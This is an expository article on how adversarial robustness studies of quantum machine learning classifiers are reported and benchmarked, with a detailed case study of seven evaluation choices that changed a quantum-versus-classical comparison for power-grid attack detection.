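# Reporting and Benchmarking Standards for Adversarial Robustness Studies of Quantum Machine Learning Models

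## Quantum classifiers, attacks on them, and the missing common standard

A quantum classifier is a machine learning model that uses a quantum circuit to sort inputs into classes, such as normal and malicious network traffic. It encodes ordinary data as the state of a few quantum bits (qubits), transforms that state with a sequence of operations (gates), and measures the result to get a label. Today's models are small. Most run in simulation on ordinary computers, and some run on the noisy quantum processors that companies such as IBM offer over the internet.

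Quantum classifiers, like classical ones, make mistakes when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), by Sirui Lu, Lu-Ming Duan and Dong-Ling Deng, showed this with concrete examples, and researchers have since published attacks, defences and robustness comparisons. The results are hard to compare because of the details of how these models reach a label and what an attacker may change.

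### From input to label

The state of one qubit is a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes.

Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026), in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a four-qubit classifier to tell benign network traffic from a denial-of-service attack, a flood of requests meant to knock a server offline. Each input describes a network connection by 78 statistics. To fit the data to four qubits, they first use principal component analysis to replace the 78 statistics with four weighted combinations, which keep about 62% of the variance. They then rescale these four numbers to lie between 0 and π and use each one as a rotation angle, a method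 called angle encoding. A qubit that starts in |0⟩ and goes through the rotation R_Y(x) ends up in the state cos(x/2)|0⟩ + sin(x/2)|1⟩.

The trainable part comes next and has three layers. Each layer applies two rotations with adjustable angles to every qubit and links the four qubits with a ring of CNOT gates, which flip one qubit depending on the state of its neighbour. This gives 24 adjustable angles in total. A classical optimizer sets them by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data.

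The last step is to measure the first qubit. Each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, and the average is written ⟨Z⟩. The classifier labels the input "benign" if the average is positive and "attack" if it is negative. Each run of the circuit yields a single 0 or 1, so on real hardware the average comes from many runs, or shots. This study used 1,024 shots per circuit, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 when the average is near zero.

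The distance of ⟨Z⟩ from zero strongly affects robustness. For example, with one qubit and no trainable layers, ⟨Z⟩ is cos x. Inputs of 0.8 and 1.5 give ⟨Z⟩ values of 0.70 and 0.07, so both are labelled "benign". Increasing the second input by 0.1, to 1.6, changes ⟨Z⟩ to −0.03 and flips the label, while the first input would have to increase by nearly 0.8.

The main alternative to angle encoding is amplitude encoding, which scales the whole feature vector to length one and writes it into the 2ⁿ amplitudes of n qubits. Nine qubits can then hold 512 features, compared with nine in the simplest angle encoding, but preparing the state takes a longer circuit. Because the features are scaled together, changing one pixel also shifts every amplitude slightly. Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested both encodings on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, in *SoK*, a review with its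 own experiments. Without noise or attacks, their best angle-encoded model reached 83.6% accuracy and their best amplitude-encoded model 92.6%. This is a poor comparison of the encodings themselves, because the angle-encoded model received nine principal components of each image and had ten layers, while the amplitude-encoded model received 512 and had 50 layers.

Some circuits enter the same data more than once. *Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning* (Wendlinger and Tscharke, 2024), a tutorial for the PennyLane quantum software, fits a 256-pixel image into eight qubits. It spreads the pixels over the rotation angles of 32 layers, and each pixel appears three times.

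### Two model families and three ways to run them

All the models so far are variational quantum classifiers (VQCs): the training adjusts angles inside the circuit. A quantum-kernel support vector machine (QSVM) divides the work differently. Its circuit only encodes. For each pair of inputs the quantum computer estimates the overlap of their two encoded states,

K(x, x′) = |⟨φ(x)|φ(x′)⟩|²,

which is 1 when the states coincide and 0 when a measurement can tell them apart perfectly. A classical support vector machine takes the table of overlaps and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. To label a new input, it forms a weighted sum of that input's overlaps with the training inputs. Pira and Rebentrost (2026), in *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness*, describe the circuit here as a feature map and not a trainable model. The difference carries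 over to attacks: whoever wants the gradient of a QSVM has to differentiate a sum over many overlaps, and the number of circuits grows with the number of training inputs that carry weight.

Either kind of model can run in three settings. Exact simulation stores all the amplitudes and computes ⟨Z⟩ with no sampling error. Noisy simulation adds a model of device errors, commonly depolarizing noise, which with some small probability p applies one of three standard errors at random after each gate. Tracking this noise exactly takes a density matrix of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ numbers for n qubits, so nine qubits need 262,144 entries instead of 512 amplitudes.

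That burden limits the size of experiments. For their noisy runs, Ajmal and colleagues cut the training set from 1,600 samples to 400 and the random starting points from five to three. *Adversarial Robustness in Fake Quantum Simulators* (2026), a study of simulated noisy devices, reports 14% accuracy under attack with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 23.6%, about the width expected from fifty test inputs.

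The third setting is real hardware, where a compiler first rewrites the circuit for the chip. The rewritten circuit can be much deeper. On IBM's Fez processor, the depth of the four-qubit intrusion detector rose from 20 to between 87 and 100. The device's errors, which change over time, then act on this deeper circuit.

### What an attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model mislabels it after labelling the original correctly. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change δ. Usually, no single feature may change by more than ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

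The perturbation budget can also apply to the quantum state. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) calls a classifier ε-robust at a state if that state has no adversarial example within distance ε. Much of the theory concerns attackers who perturb states. In hybrid image classifiers, as *QShield* (2026) points out, the attacker changes the classical image, and the circuit receives only a learned or compressed version of it. A robustness bound for state perturbations does not carry over to image perturbations without further analysis.

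A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as getting the model to classify a 7 as a 9. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the trained parameters and the gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs.

Gray-box access lies between white-box and black-box access, but researchers define it differently, so two gray-box results may assume attackers with quite different knowledge. Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey with the same main title as the 2020 paper, give the example of an insider at a cloud provider who knows the encoding circuit but not the trainable one. For Nowmi and colleagues, the gray-box attacker may see compiled circuits and encoded states but not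 the full set of parameters.

The standard white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training changes the parameters to lower the loss L. The attack leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise it:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here f(x) is the model's output and y is the true label. The sign of the gradient shows, for each feature, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only this sign and moves every feature by the full ε in one step. In the one-qubit example with x = 1.5 and the true label "benign", the loss grows as cos x falls, so the sign is positive, and a budget of 0.1 moves x to 1.6, which the model misclassifies. Ajmal and colleagues also clip the result to the range from 0 to π so it remains a valid input.

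Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the form that *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) uses, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Proj[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))]

where α is the step size and Proj pulls back any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value. One step with α = ε is FGSM again. Because PGD recomputes the gradient along the way, it can follow a loss surface that bends. In Wendlinger and Tscharke's tutorial, ten steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.1 bring a nearly perfect classifier of four symbols down to an accuracy of about 10%, well below the 25% that guessing would give.

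PGD's extra steps do not always make it more effective than FGSM. *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) attacked a two-qubit model on a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons, and both methods lowered average accuracy from 0.880 to 0.811. The study also tested what it calls a quantum state perturbation, which adds random noise to the encoding angles, and accuracy was 0.884. This is weak evidence of quantum resistance, because the noise was random rather than optimized to cause errors.

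Ajmal and colleagues compared FGSM with random perturbations. On one of their models, FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.05 caused the model to miss 48.9% of the malicious samples it had previously detected. Random perturbations within the same budget caused it to miss 2.0%.

Their second model lost no accuracy at that budget. It had the same circuit, data and preprocessing as the first, and its accuracy without attack was similar (92.2% against 86.8%). The training procedure differed, and with it the median distance of ⟨Z⟩ from zero, which was 0.54 in the second model and 0.07 in the first. They tried to separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the distance but could not. Still, a write-up that gave only the circuit, dataset and accuracy would have made the two models look nearly the same.

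An attacker cannot backpropagate through a measurement on a real device. The attacker can instead use the parameter-shift rule, running the circuit once with an angle raised by π/2 and once with it lowered by π/2, then halving the difference between the results. This takes two circuits per angle, so for the four-feature detector FGSM needs eight circuits and ten-step PGD needs eighty, each with its own shots. Most attackers in the literature compute gradients in simulation.

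An attacker without access to the model's gradients can still mount a transfer attack. The attacker sends inputs to the target model, collects the labels it returns, and trains a surrogate model on them. The attacker then runs PGD on the surrogate and submits the resulting inputs to the target. Whether this works depends on how closely the two models' decision boundaries agree.

Ajmal and colleagues use "transfer" more narrowly. They built adversarial examples on an exact simulator and ran them on IBM Fez with the same trained angles. At a budget of 0.30, the attack succeeded on 30% of samples in simulation and 28% on the chip; at 0.50, it succeeded on 70% and 74%, with 50 samples each time. So the simulator was a good substitute for this chip at this size. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work if the attacker had to guess the model.

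All of these are evasion attacks, which act on inputs after training. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data. When Ajmal and colleagues relabelled 5% or 10% of the malicious training samples as benign, their detector still caught every attack in the test set, but at 15% it missed 38.7% of them. Backdoor attacks combine the two: the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training and uses it later. Evasion is the main subject from here on, and the kind of attack that researchers have studied most.

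### Results that do not line up

In their survey, Razavi-Far and colleagues count the lack of standard benchmarks among the field's main open problems. Studies use different datasets, encodings, perturbation limits, attack configurations and metrics. They conclude that "reported improvements are usually unreliable". They infer this from the variety of set-ups, which the survey's tables show clearly, but no one reran the experiments to check it.

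Its overview of attacks has eight entries for evasion. Six include MNIST, and other datasets cover malware, celebrity faces and radio signals. The circuits have between 2 and 12 qubits and depths from 5 to 1,000, though two entries list no depth. Five entries limit the largest change to any feature, and the other three use other distances. The table has no column for the size of the perturbation budget or for the encoding. A companion table on defences lists encodings, but it lacks a qubit count for five of its 21 entries and a circuit depth for eight. Some of those may be theoretical works with no circuit to describe.

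Even the same numerical budget can allow perturbations of different relative sizes. *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* (2026) shows FGSM with ε = 0.30 on MNIST images, and *Differentiable Architecture Search for Adversarially Robust Quantum Computer Vision* (2026) runs four attacks at 0.3. Ajmal and colleagues also test 0.30, but they apply it to an encoding angle that runs from 0 to π, where it is 9.5% of the range. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1, it would be 30%.

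Sen (2026) similarly argues in *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* that quantum machine learning has no standard framework comparable to the well-established benchmarks, such as FGSM and PGD, that classical researchers use to evaluate robustness. This is slightly inaccurate, because FGSM and PGD are attacks, and quantum researchers already use both routinely. They have not agreed on which data to use, what attack budget to allow and on which scale, how many steps to run, or which baseline to compare against. Sen also calls for benchmarks that cover quantum and hybrid attacks as well as classical ones. This is harder to achieve because the budgets for quantum and hybrid attacks are measured in different units from those for classical attacks.

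The lack of a common standard extends beyond security research. *Quantum Circuit-Based Learning Models* (2026), a review of the whole field, finds that some studies compare a hybrid model with a separate classical one, some replace the quantum part with a classical part in the same architecture, and some remove the quantum part. Pira and Rebentrost add that there are no standard quantum-native datasets, so researchers use synthetic or repurposed classical data.

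Some of this variety is legitimate. A malware detector and a classifier for phases of matter need different data, and a single compulsory dataset would suit neither. Requiring a full record of each evaluation would be less restrictive, and it would at least let readers see which differences between two studies could explain their results. Razavi-Far and colleagues list most of what the record should include: the threat model, the perturbation limit, accuracy with and without attack, the number of queries in black-box settings, the noise model and whether it comes from a real device, the encoding, circuit size, optimizer settings, and repeated runs with confidence intervals. It should also include a classical baseline and released code. The table compares these items with what one fairly thorough study discloses.

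| Part of the record | What it has to state | Ajmal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation and scores | Distance, budget, scale of the features, accuracy before attack, score under attack | Nine budgets from 0.05 to 1.00 on angles from 0 to π; success counted only on malicious samples the model had caught |
| Attack | Goal, access, method, number of steps, queries | White-box FGSM in one step, with random noise for comparison; PGD left for later |
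| Data, model and baseline | Dataset, preprocessing, encoding, circuit, training, classical comparison | 2,000 training and 500 test samples, four angles, four qubits, three layers; no classical model |
| Execution | Exact simulation, noise model or device, with its condition at the time | All three settings; IBM Fez with 1,024 shots, each job within one calibration state, typical gate errors to the order of magnitude |
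| Code and runs | Software, seeds, repeats, intervals, result files | Public code and results; five seeded starting points, three under noise; 95% intervals for the main proportions |

The study shows that one quantum detector is far easier to fool than another, and that the attack still works on a real chip. Because the study did not include a classical model, it does not show whether a classical detector using the same four features would have been more robust.

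## Seven evaluation choices that changed one comparison

*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) compared six classical and two quantum detectors of cyberattacks on power grids, then reran parts of the comparison, changing one evaluation choice at a time. Seven choices each changed a reported result, although the model families stayed the same.

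### Data, models and scores

Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded the data from a laboratory power system with two generators, two lines and four protective relays. Each row has 128 features from sensors, relays and logs, and is labeled as an attack or a natural event. The public release has 15 files with 78,368 usable rows, of which 71% are attacks.

The classical models are logistic regression, three ensembles of decision trees (random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM), a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), and a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel (RBF-SVM). The RBF-SVM is the natural counterpart to the QSVM, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the overlap of two quantum states. The RBF-SVM instead uses exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which shrinks towards zero as the inputs move apart. The QSVM and the other quantum model, a VQC, both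 ran in exact simulation. All eight families had the same tuning budget, and most results are averages over up to ten random seeds.

The quantum models need one qubit per feature, so principal component analysis first reduces the 128 features to 8, 12 or 16 components. The QSVM also needs the overlap of every pair of training rows, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rows, so every model in the matched comparison trains on only 2,000 rows. These restrictions lower LightGBM's score from about 0.91, with all the features and 47,020 training rows, to about 0.60, with 16 components and 2,000 rows.

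The score is macro-F1. For each class, precision P is the share of rows predicted to be in the class that belong to it, and recall R is the share of the class's rows that the model labels correctly. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 values, so the less common natural events count as much as the attacks.

On these data, a detector can get a macro-F1 of 0.5 without using the input. If it labels a random 71% of rows "attack", matching the share of attacks in the data, its precision and recall are both 0.71 for attacks and 0.29 for natural events, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.50. A detector that labels every row "attack" has an F1 of 0.83 for attacks and zero for natural events, which gives 0.415. Islam and Shihavuddin use both numbers as chance floors. A score far below 0.415 means that the detector is systematically wrong, and a detector that gets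 every label wrong would score zero. The floors depend on the class balance, so with equal classes, labeling every row "attack" would score 0.333.

Without any attack, the best classical model at eight features, XGBoost, scored 0.597. The QSVM scored 0.564 and the VQC 0.514, so all three were fairly close to random guessing. A separate test used artificial labels designed to suit the quantum kernels, to check that the method could detect a quantum lead at all. On those labels, the quantum kernel beat the classical models in all eight configurations. On the real labels, spreading the encoding angles more evenly shrank XGBoost's lead over the best quantum kernel from about 0.03 to 0.017, so part of that lead came from how the inputs had been scaled.

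### Random rows or whole files

A common way to make a test set is a row-level split, which shuffles all the rows and sets some aside. In this dataset, neighbouring rows come from moments close together in one continuous recording, and many are nearly identical. Under the row-level split, 45.8% of test rows had a near-copy in the training set, and the full-feature LightGBM scored 0.905.

Holding out whole files instead reduced the share of test rows with a near-copy to 5.0% and the score to 0.594. The model settings and data transforms were the same in both runs. Retuning the model for the new split recovered only 0.009, so settings tuned for the old split don't explain the drop. Most of the drop came from natural events, which the detector now mostly labelled as attacks.

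The score inflation caused by the leak fades with the distance between a test row and its nearest training row in the file, with a decay length of 2.5 rows, so leaving a gap of several rows between training and test data would remove most of it. Splitting by time within each block of rows from one scenario gave 0.601, almost the same as holding out whole files.

The choice of split also affects the comparison between quantum and classical models. Under the row-level split, XGBoost led the QSVM by 0.031 at eight features. On held-out files, XGBoost was only 0.032 above random guessing and the QSVM 0.023, and their order reversed in 7 of 20 choices of files. Some model families also benefit from near-copies much more than others, so a ranking on shuffled rows partly measures how well each model memorizes rows.

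Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, found a smaller effect on different recordings. Their random forest scored 0.96 on shuffled half-second windows, 0.93 when they kept neighbouring windows together, and 0.88 when they trained it on earlier data and tested it on later data. They attribute the first drop to leakage and most of the rest to drift, a change in conditions over time. The order of the models changed here too. A neural network that read five consecutive windows had the highest shuffled score, 0.99, but fell to 0.87 on later data, slightly below the random forest.

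### A badly fitted surrogate

Islam and Shihavuddin attacked the eight-feature detectors with 20-step PGD. Their main budget let the attacker move each component by up to 0.5σ, where σ is that component's standard deviation over the training data. To study transfer, they built adversarial examples on the MLP and tried them on the VQC, then did the reverse.

The MLP's adversarial examples lowered the VQC's score by 0.268, which is 4.6 times the 0.058 drop that the VQC's examples caused in the MLP's score. A reader could easily take this as evidence that quantum models are much more exposed to attacks from classical surrogates than classical models are to attacks from quantum surrogates.

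The VQC's adversarial examples appeared weak because of how the MLP was trained. Training for the other models gave more weight to natural events to offset the excess of attack rows, but scikit-learn's MLPClassifier, used for the MLP, has no setting for class weights. Without them, the MLP labelled 96.6% of rows "attack" and scored 0.031 below random guessing before any adversarial attack, which left few predictions for the VQC's examples to change.

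As a control, they trained the same MLP with balanced weights. The VQC's adversarial examples now lowered the MLP's score by 0.242, and the MLP's examples lowered the VQC's score by 0.211, a ratio of 0.9. A separately written version of the network gave a ratio of 1.0. A generally weaker attack doesn't explain the change in the ratio, because the new MLP's examples lowered the classical models' scores by 0.204, about as much as the old MLP's did (0.208).

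With the RBF-SVM as the surrogate, the ratio dropped to 0.006. This surrogate was the most accurate of the three, which fits the idea that a surrogate's quality drives the ratio, but it is also a different kind of model, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It is also unclear exactly how the poor fit raised the damage to the VQC. One explanation, that the unweighted MLP pushes every input in the same direction, was tested and rejected. The safe conclusion is that a transfer ratio describes a particular pair of trained models, and that readers need each surrogate's unattacked score next to its chance floor.

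### Transferred attacks and scores at chance

In the main robustness table, the MLP and the VQC were attacked directly with PGD, while every other model was tested on the adversarial examples built on the unweighted MLP. The table ranked the models by retention, which is the score under attack divided by the score before the attack. The QSVM came first with 0.886 and the VQC last with 0.060.

The QSVM's first place is very weak evidence of its robustness. Its score fell from 0.563 to 0.499, which gives a retention of 0.886 (0.499/0.563). Random guessing scores 0.500 on those rows, so the attack had removed the QSVM's whole advantage over guessing. Retention is misleading for weak models because their scores start close to what guessing would achieve. A detector that fell from 0.95 to 0.50 would have a retention of only 0.53, although both detectors would end up no better than guessing.

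The QSVM had also faced a weaker attack than the VQC. When Islam and Shihavuddin differentiated the quantum kernel through the simulator and attacked the QSVM directly, its score fell to 0.013 and its retention to 0.023, compared with a retention of 0.917 under the transferred attack in the same run. (The 0.886 in the main table is an average over ten seeds of the surrogate.) Better surrogates closed only part of this gap, with retention at 0.74 for examples from the balanced MLP and 0.70 for examples from the RBF-SVM.

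Classical models also looked much stronger under transferred attacks than under attacks crafted against them. Logistic regression kept 0.838 of its score under the transferred attack and 0.214 under its own. The balanced MLP kept 0.498 and 0.076, respectively, and the RBF-SVM kept 0.707 and 0.243.

This is expected, since a white-box attacker can do anything a transfer attacker can. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, therefore tells evaluators to check that transferred attacks succeed less often than white-box ones. A high score under a transferred attack is only an upper bound on robustness.

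Decision trees are harder to test on equal terms because their outputs change in jumps and have no useful gradient. White-box attacks designed for trees exist, but this study ran only Square search, which tries random changes to an input and uses the model's confidence scores to keep those that raise its error. With about 600 queries per input, Square search reduced XGBoost to 0.088, compared with 0.340 under the transferred attack. The tree models' results under transferred attacks are therefore also upper bounds, and none of the top three models in the original ranking had yet been attacked directly.

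### The attacker's objective and the size of the change

Even a white-box attack on a single model can give quite different results. PGD normally increases the classification loss, which is highest for confident wrong answers. Against the QSVM, this produced the score of 0.013, with nearly every label inverted.

The next attack moved the input away from the training examples the QSVM relies on. A support vector machine adds a constant to its weighted sum of similarities to those examples. If the attack makes every similarity small, the constant mostly determines the output, so the model gives nearly every input the same label. Under this attack, the lowest score at any tested budget was 0.441, at 2σ, where the QSVM gave 96% of rows the same label. At budgets up to 0.5σ, the scores stayed between 0.49 and 0.57.

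A grid operator would easily notice a detector that always gives the same answer, but one that gives varied, confident and wrong answers can appear to be working. An evaluation that tests only one objective could miss one of these failures, and readers can't tell which failure a score measures unless the report states the objective.

Under the loss-raising attack, the RBF-SVM's similarities shrank to almost nothing at large budgets, while the QSVM's did not. The researchers first attributed this to the quantum encoding, whose rotation angles repeat, so an input can never move arbitrarily far away. They dropped this explanation after changing only the attack's objective, which reduced the QSVM's average similarity to 0.027 of its original value, compared with 0.167 under the loss-raising attack.

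The fifth choice is which perturbation size within the budget to report the score at. An attacker who may change each component by up to 0.5σ can also change it by only 0.1σ, so a larger budget should never help the defender. Yet the RBF-SVM kept 0.685 of its score at 0.5σ and only 0.243 at 0.1σ.

The RBF-SVM's kernel explains why the model can score higher under a larger perturbation. A small perturbation moves an input into the region of the wrong class. A larger one can move it so far from all the training data that the kernel similarities approach zero and the model labels everything "attack". This constant answer scores about 0.40, much better than the inverted answers at 0.1σ. Reporting the score only at the largest allowed perturbation therefore makes the RBF-SVM look fairly robust, although a smaller one defeats it.

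The control is to test several sizes and report the lowest score within the budget. This lowered the QSVM's retention from 0.064 to 0.023. The QSVM still scored below the RBF-SVM, but the gap in retention shrank from 0.62 to 0.22.

Carlini and colleagues treat a score that rises with the budget as a sign of a faulty attack. Islam and Shihavuddin accept that their 20 steps had not found the best attack available at the larger budgets. Taking the lowest score across budgets only partly fixes this, because a stronger attack could lower the scores further. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) gives another reason to test several budgets, which is that two models' robustness curves can cross, so a ranking at one budget may reverse at another. That didn't happen with these two kernel machines, since the QSVM scored lower at every budget tested.

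### A black-box attack with a random start

The last two choices concern HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the labels a model returns. It looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so a larger reported distance suggests a more robust model. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) sets out the method:

1. Find any input that the model labels differently from the original.
2. Repeatedly halve the line between this point and the original to reach the edge of the wrongly labelled region.
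3. Try small random changes around that edge point. The labels they produce indicate which way leads deeper into the wrong region.
4. Take a step in that direction, return to the edge by halving again, and repeat.

The method isn't guaranteed to find the shortest distance. The paper proves that an idealized version with exact gradients converges to a stationary point, where small moves along the boundary no longer reduce the distance. A closer adversarial example may exist elsewhere, and the starting point can determine which example the attack finds.

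Islam and Shihavuddin used a popular software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which picks the attack's starting point at random without a fixed seed. Across ten runs on the QSVM with identical settings and about 600 queries per input, the median distance over 100 test rows ranged from 0.57σ to 4.99σ. The averages for the classical models ranged from 0.01σ to 0.88σ. A single run could therefore have placed the QSVM among the classical models or made it look more than five times as robust as the best of them.

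The median was unstable partly because it mixed two groups. The QSVM labelled 33 of the 100 rows "natural" before the attack, and these needed a median change of only 0.02σ. It labelled the other 67 "attack", and their median was 6.45σ in a later set of five runs. When all the rows are sorted by distance, the "natural" rows come first, so the overall median falls about a quarter of the way into the "attack" rows. The overall median varied by 42% between runs, while the median of the "attack" rows varied by only 13%. Studies can control for this by running the attack several times, reporting the spread and separating the rows by their original label.

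For some models, the attack often failed to start. The library tries 100 random points for each input and returns the input unchanged if none has a different label. It found a starting point for only 24% of the rows with the RBF-SVM and 28% with the random forest. The distances for these two models cover only those rows, nearly all of which the model had labelled "natural". They aren't comparable with distances over the full test set.

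The study compared the attack's distances with random noise to check whether they were close to the true minimum, which repeating the attack doesn't show. The QSVM had seemed the hardest model to fool with HopSkipJump, but random noise of up to 0.5σ per component changed 45% of its predictions, more than for any other model and well above the RBF-SVM's 24%.

The row-by-row comparison is more conclusive. Among the 67 rows that the QSVM labelled "attack", noise changed the label of 28 in at least two of three draws. The noise therefore produced an adversarial example within 0.5σ of each of these 28 rows. HopSkipJump certainly overestimated the distance for 22 to 27 of them, depending on the run, because it reported values above 0.5σ.

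A likely cause is that the QSVM's decision regions are interleaved. If the line from a wrongly labelled point back to the original crosses the boundary several times, repeated halving can end at a crossing far from the original. Along random directions within 0.5σ, the QSVM's label changed more than once in 26% of cases, compared with 17% for the RBF-SVM. However, these figures do not count crossings along the attack's own path, and HopSkipJump also overestimated some distances for LightGBM, which has no kernel.

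Using more queries reduced the error but did not remove it. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, the median distance for a network trained on MNIST, measured as the largest change to any pixel, fell from 0.235 at 1,000 queries to 0.136 at 20,000. In the power-grid study, raising the number of queries from about 600 to 10,900 lowered the QSVM's overall median from 2.70σ to 0.42σ, below the MLP's 0.72σ. Under a rule the researchers had written beforehand, this meant that the QSVM's apparent robustness was a result of too few queries. In a later exploratory analysis of individual rows, however, the attack still placed 18 to 22 of the 28 noise-sensitive rows beyond 0.5σ, and the median for all 67 "attack" rows was still 4.08σ. The contradiction with the noise results doesn't depend on a statistical threshold.

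### Replications on other data

Islam and Shihavuddin repeated the main checks on other data to see which effects were specific to the original dataset. They used traffic from a laboratory gas pipeline's control system and two simulated power grids, with 14 and 118 connection points (buses). They set a threshold for each check before seeing its result, although they judged a few cells by stricter rules or rules set later. The table gives the size of each effect and whether it reproduced.

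| Choice and measure of its effect | Original data | Gas pipeline | 14-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split: drop in macro-F1 when whole groups are held out | 0.311 | 0.051, yes | 0.009, no | 0.026, in part |
| Surrogate: factor by which balanced weights change the transfer ratio | 5.29 | 1.12, no | 1.01, no | 1.01, no |
| Own attack: QSVM retention under transfer minus retention under its own attack | 0.89 | 0.56, yes | 0.05, no | 0.08, no |
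| Objective: different attack goals give different results | 0.43 in macro-F1 | Yes, judged by rankings | Not checked | Not checked |
| Size of change: RBF-SVM retention at the full budget minus its lowest value | 0.44 | 0.10, in part | 0.02, no | 0.02, no |
| Random start: relative spread of the QSVM's distance | 0.41 | 0.12, in part | Not checked | Not checked |
| Random noise: QSVM label changes divided by RBF-SVM label changes | 1.86 | 0.97, no | Not checked | Not checked |

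On the gas data, three of the seven effects reproduced and two did so in part. Two of the three reproduced only by narrow margins. The split effect passed its threshold of 0.05 by 0.001, which is less than the 0.013 spread across the five held-out time blocks. The objective effect depended on HopSkipJump ranking the QSVM ahead of the VQC by 0.004σ, which is also within the variation between runs. Only the difference between a transferred attack and the QSVM's own attack reproduced by a wide margin.

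The gas results also depend on a change to the data preparation. Some injected pressure readings were as large as 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the original scaling reduced all ordinary readings to a single value. After seeing the first results, the researchers converted the pressure readings to a logarithmic scale and retuned the models, but kept the same thresholds. Under the original scaling, two effects had reproduced in full and two in part.

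None of the four effects checked on the simulated grids reproduced in full. The reason is clear for two of them. The simulated rows have no near-copies to leak between training and test sets, and balancing the weights changed almost nothing because the surrogates already fitted the data well. The small gap between transferred and direct attacks may be related to the attack budget. Random noise of 0.5σ reduced the QSVM and every nonlinear classical model to the score of a constant detector, so a stronger attack had less room to lower the scores.

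Each control therefore matters where the data or models have the weakness it guards against. The 0.31 drop from the row-level split does not predict the inflation in another dataset, and a study that finds no drop hasn't shown that the check was unnecessary. The researchers present the seven controls as a checklist, and most are easy enough to run before anyone knows whether they will matter.

### Limits of the comparison

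All the quantum results come from exact simulation. In a limited test of measurement error, training and testing the main QSVM with 1,024 shots per circuit lowered its macro-F1 by 0.058 even without an attack, to about 0.505, which is almost exactly chance level. The study gives no evidence about how the attacks would behave on a real quantum processor.

The attacked detectors were also weak. On the rows used for the attacks, they scored between 0.47 and 0.63 before any perturbation, and most of these experiments used the row-level split, with its leaked near-copies. When the researchers retested two of the main findings with whole files held out, the QSVM again scored below the RBF-SVM under direct attack, in all 20 runs, and random noise again changed more of the QSVM's predictions. Weak detectors do not fully explain the low scores under attack, since an MLP that used all 128 features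 and scored 0.776 kept only 0.119 of that under a white-box attack.

An attacker would also need coordinated control over most of the system. The attacks change the eight principal components, and translating a 0.5σ change back into the original data noticeably moves about 108 of the 128 measurements. On the simulated grids, a standard check for inconsistent measurements flagged every perturbation that ignored the physics of power flow, including random noise. Attacks that were made to obey the physics passed this check and still reduced the QSVM's score to about 0.25 and the MLP's to 0.30, from at least 0.988 for both.

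The study does not support a ranking of quantum against classical models. In the main robustness table, all 12 pairings of a quantum with a classical model differed by more than seed-to-seed variation, but some favoured the quantum model and others the classical one. Only the MLP and the VQC were tested against their own white-box attacks in that table. The QSVM and the RBF-SVM are the only closely matched pair tested against the same white-box attack. The QSVM's retention was 0.22 lower on the original data, but only 0.03 lower on the gas data and 0.08 and 0.07 lower on the two grids. These last three differences were below the thresholds set for a successful replication.

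## Perturbation sizes and robustness scores

An attack budget in radians, pixel values or standard deviations describes a change to the classical input. A quantum classifier acts on the encoded state, and the same input change can move that state a little or a lot. Fidelity, F, measures how similar two states are on a scale from 0 to 1, so infidelity, 1 − F, serves as a distance between them. Without noise, F equals the squared overlap that a QSVM uses as its kernel.

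### From input changes to state changes

If the attacker moves an angle-encoded feature from x to x + δ, the overlap of its old and new qubit states is

cos(x/2) cos((x + δ)/2) + sin(x/2) sin((x + δ)/2) = cos(δ/2),

whatever the value of x. The fidelity for this qubit is therefore cos²(δ/2). Each feature has its own qubit, so the fidelities multiply, and if all n features move by δ,

F = [cos²(δ/2)]ⁿ.

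A change of δ = 0.1 radians produces an infidelity of 0.020 with 8 qubits and 0.049 with 20. For small changes, the infidelity is roughly nδ²/4, so it grows with the number of features, n, and with the square of the change. A 20-qubit state would need a budget of about δ = 0.063 to move only as far as an 8-qubit state moves at δ = 0.1. If a larger model does worse at the same δ, part of the reason may be that the attack moved its state further.

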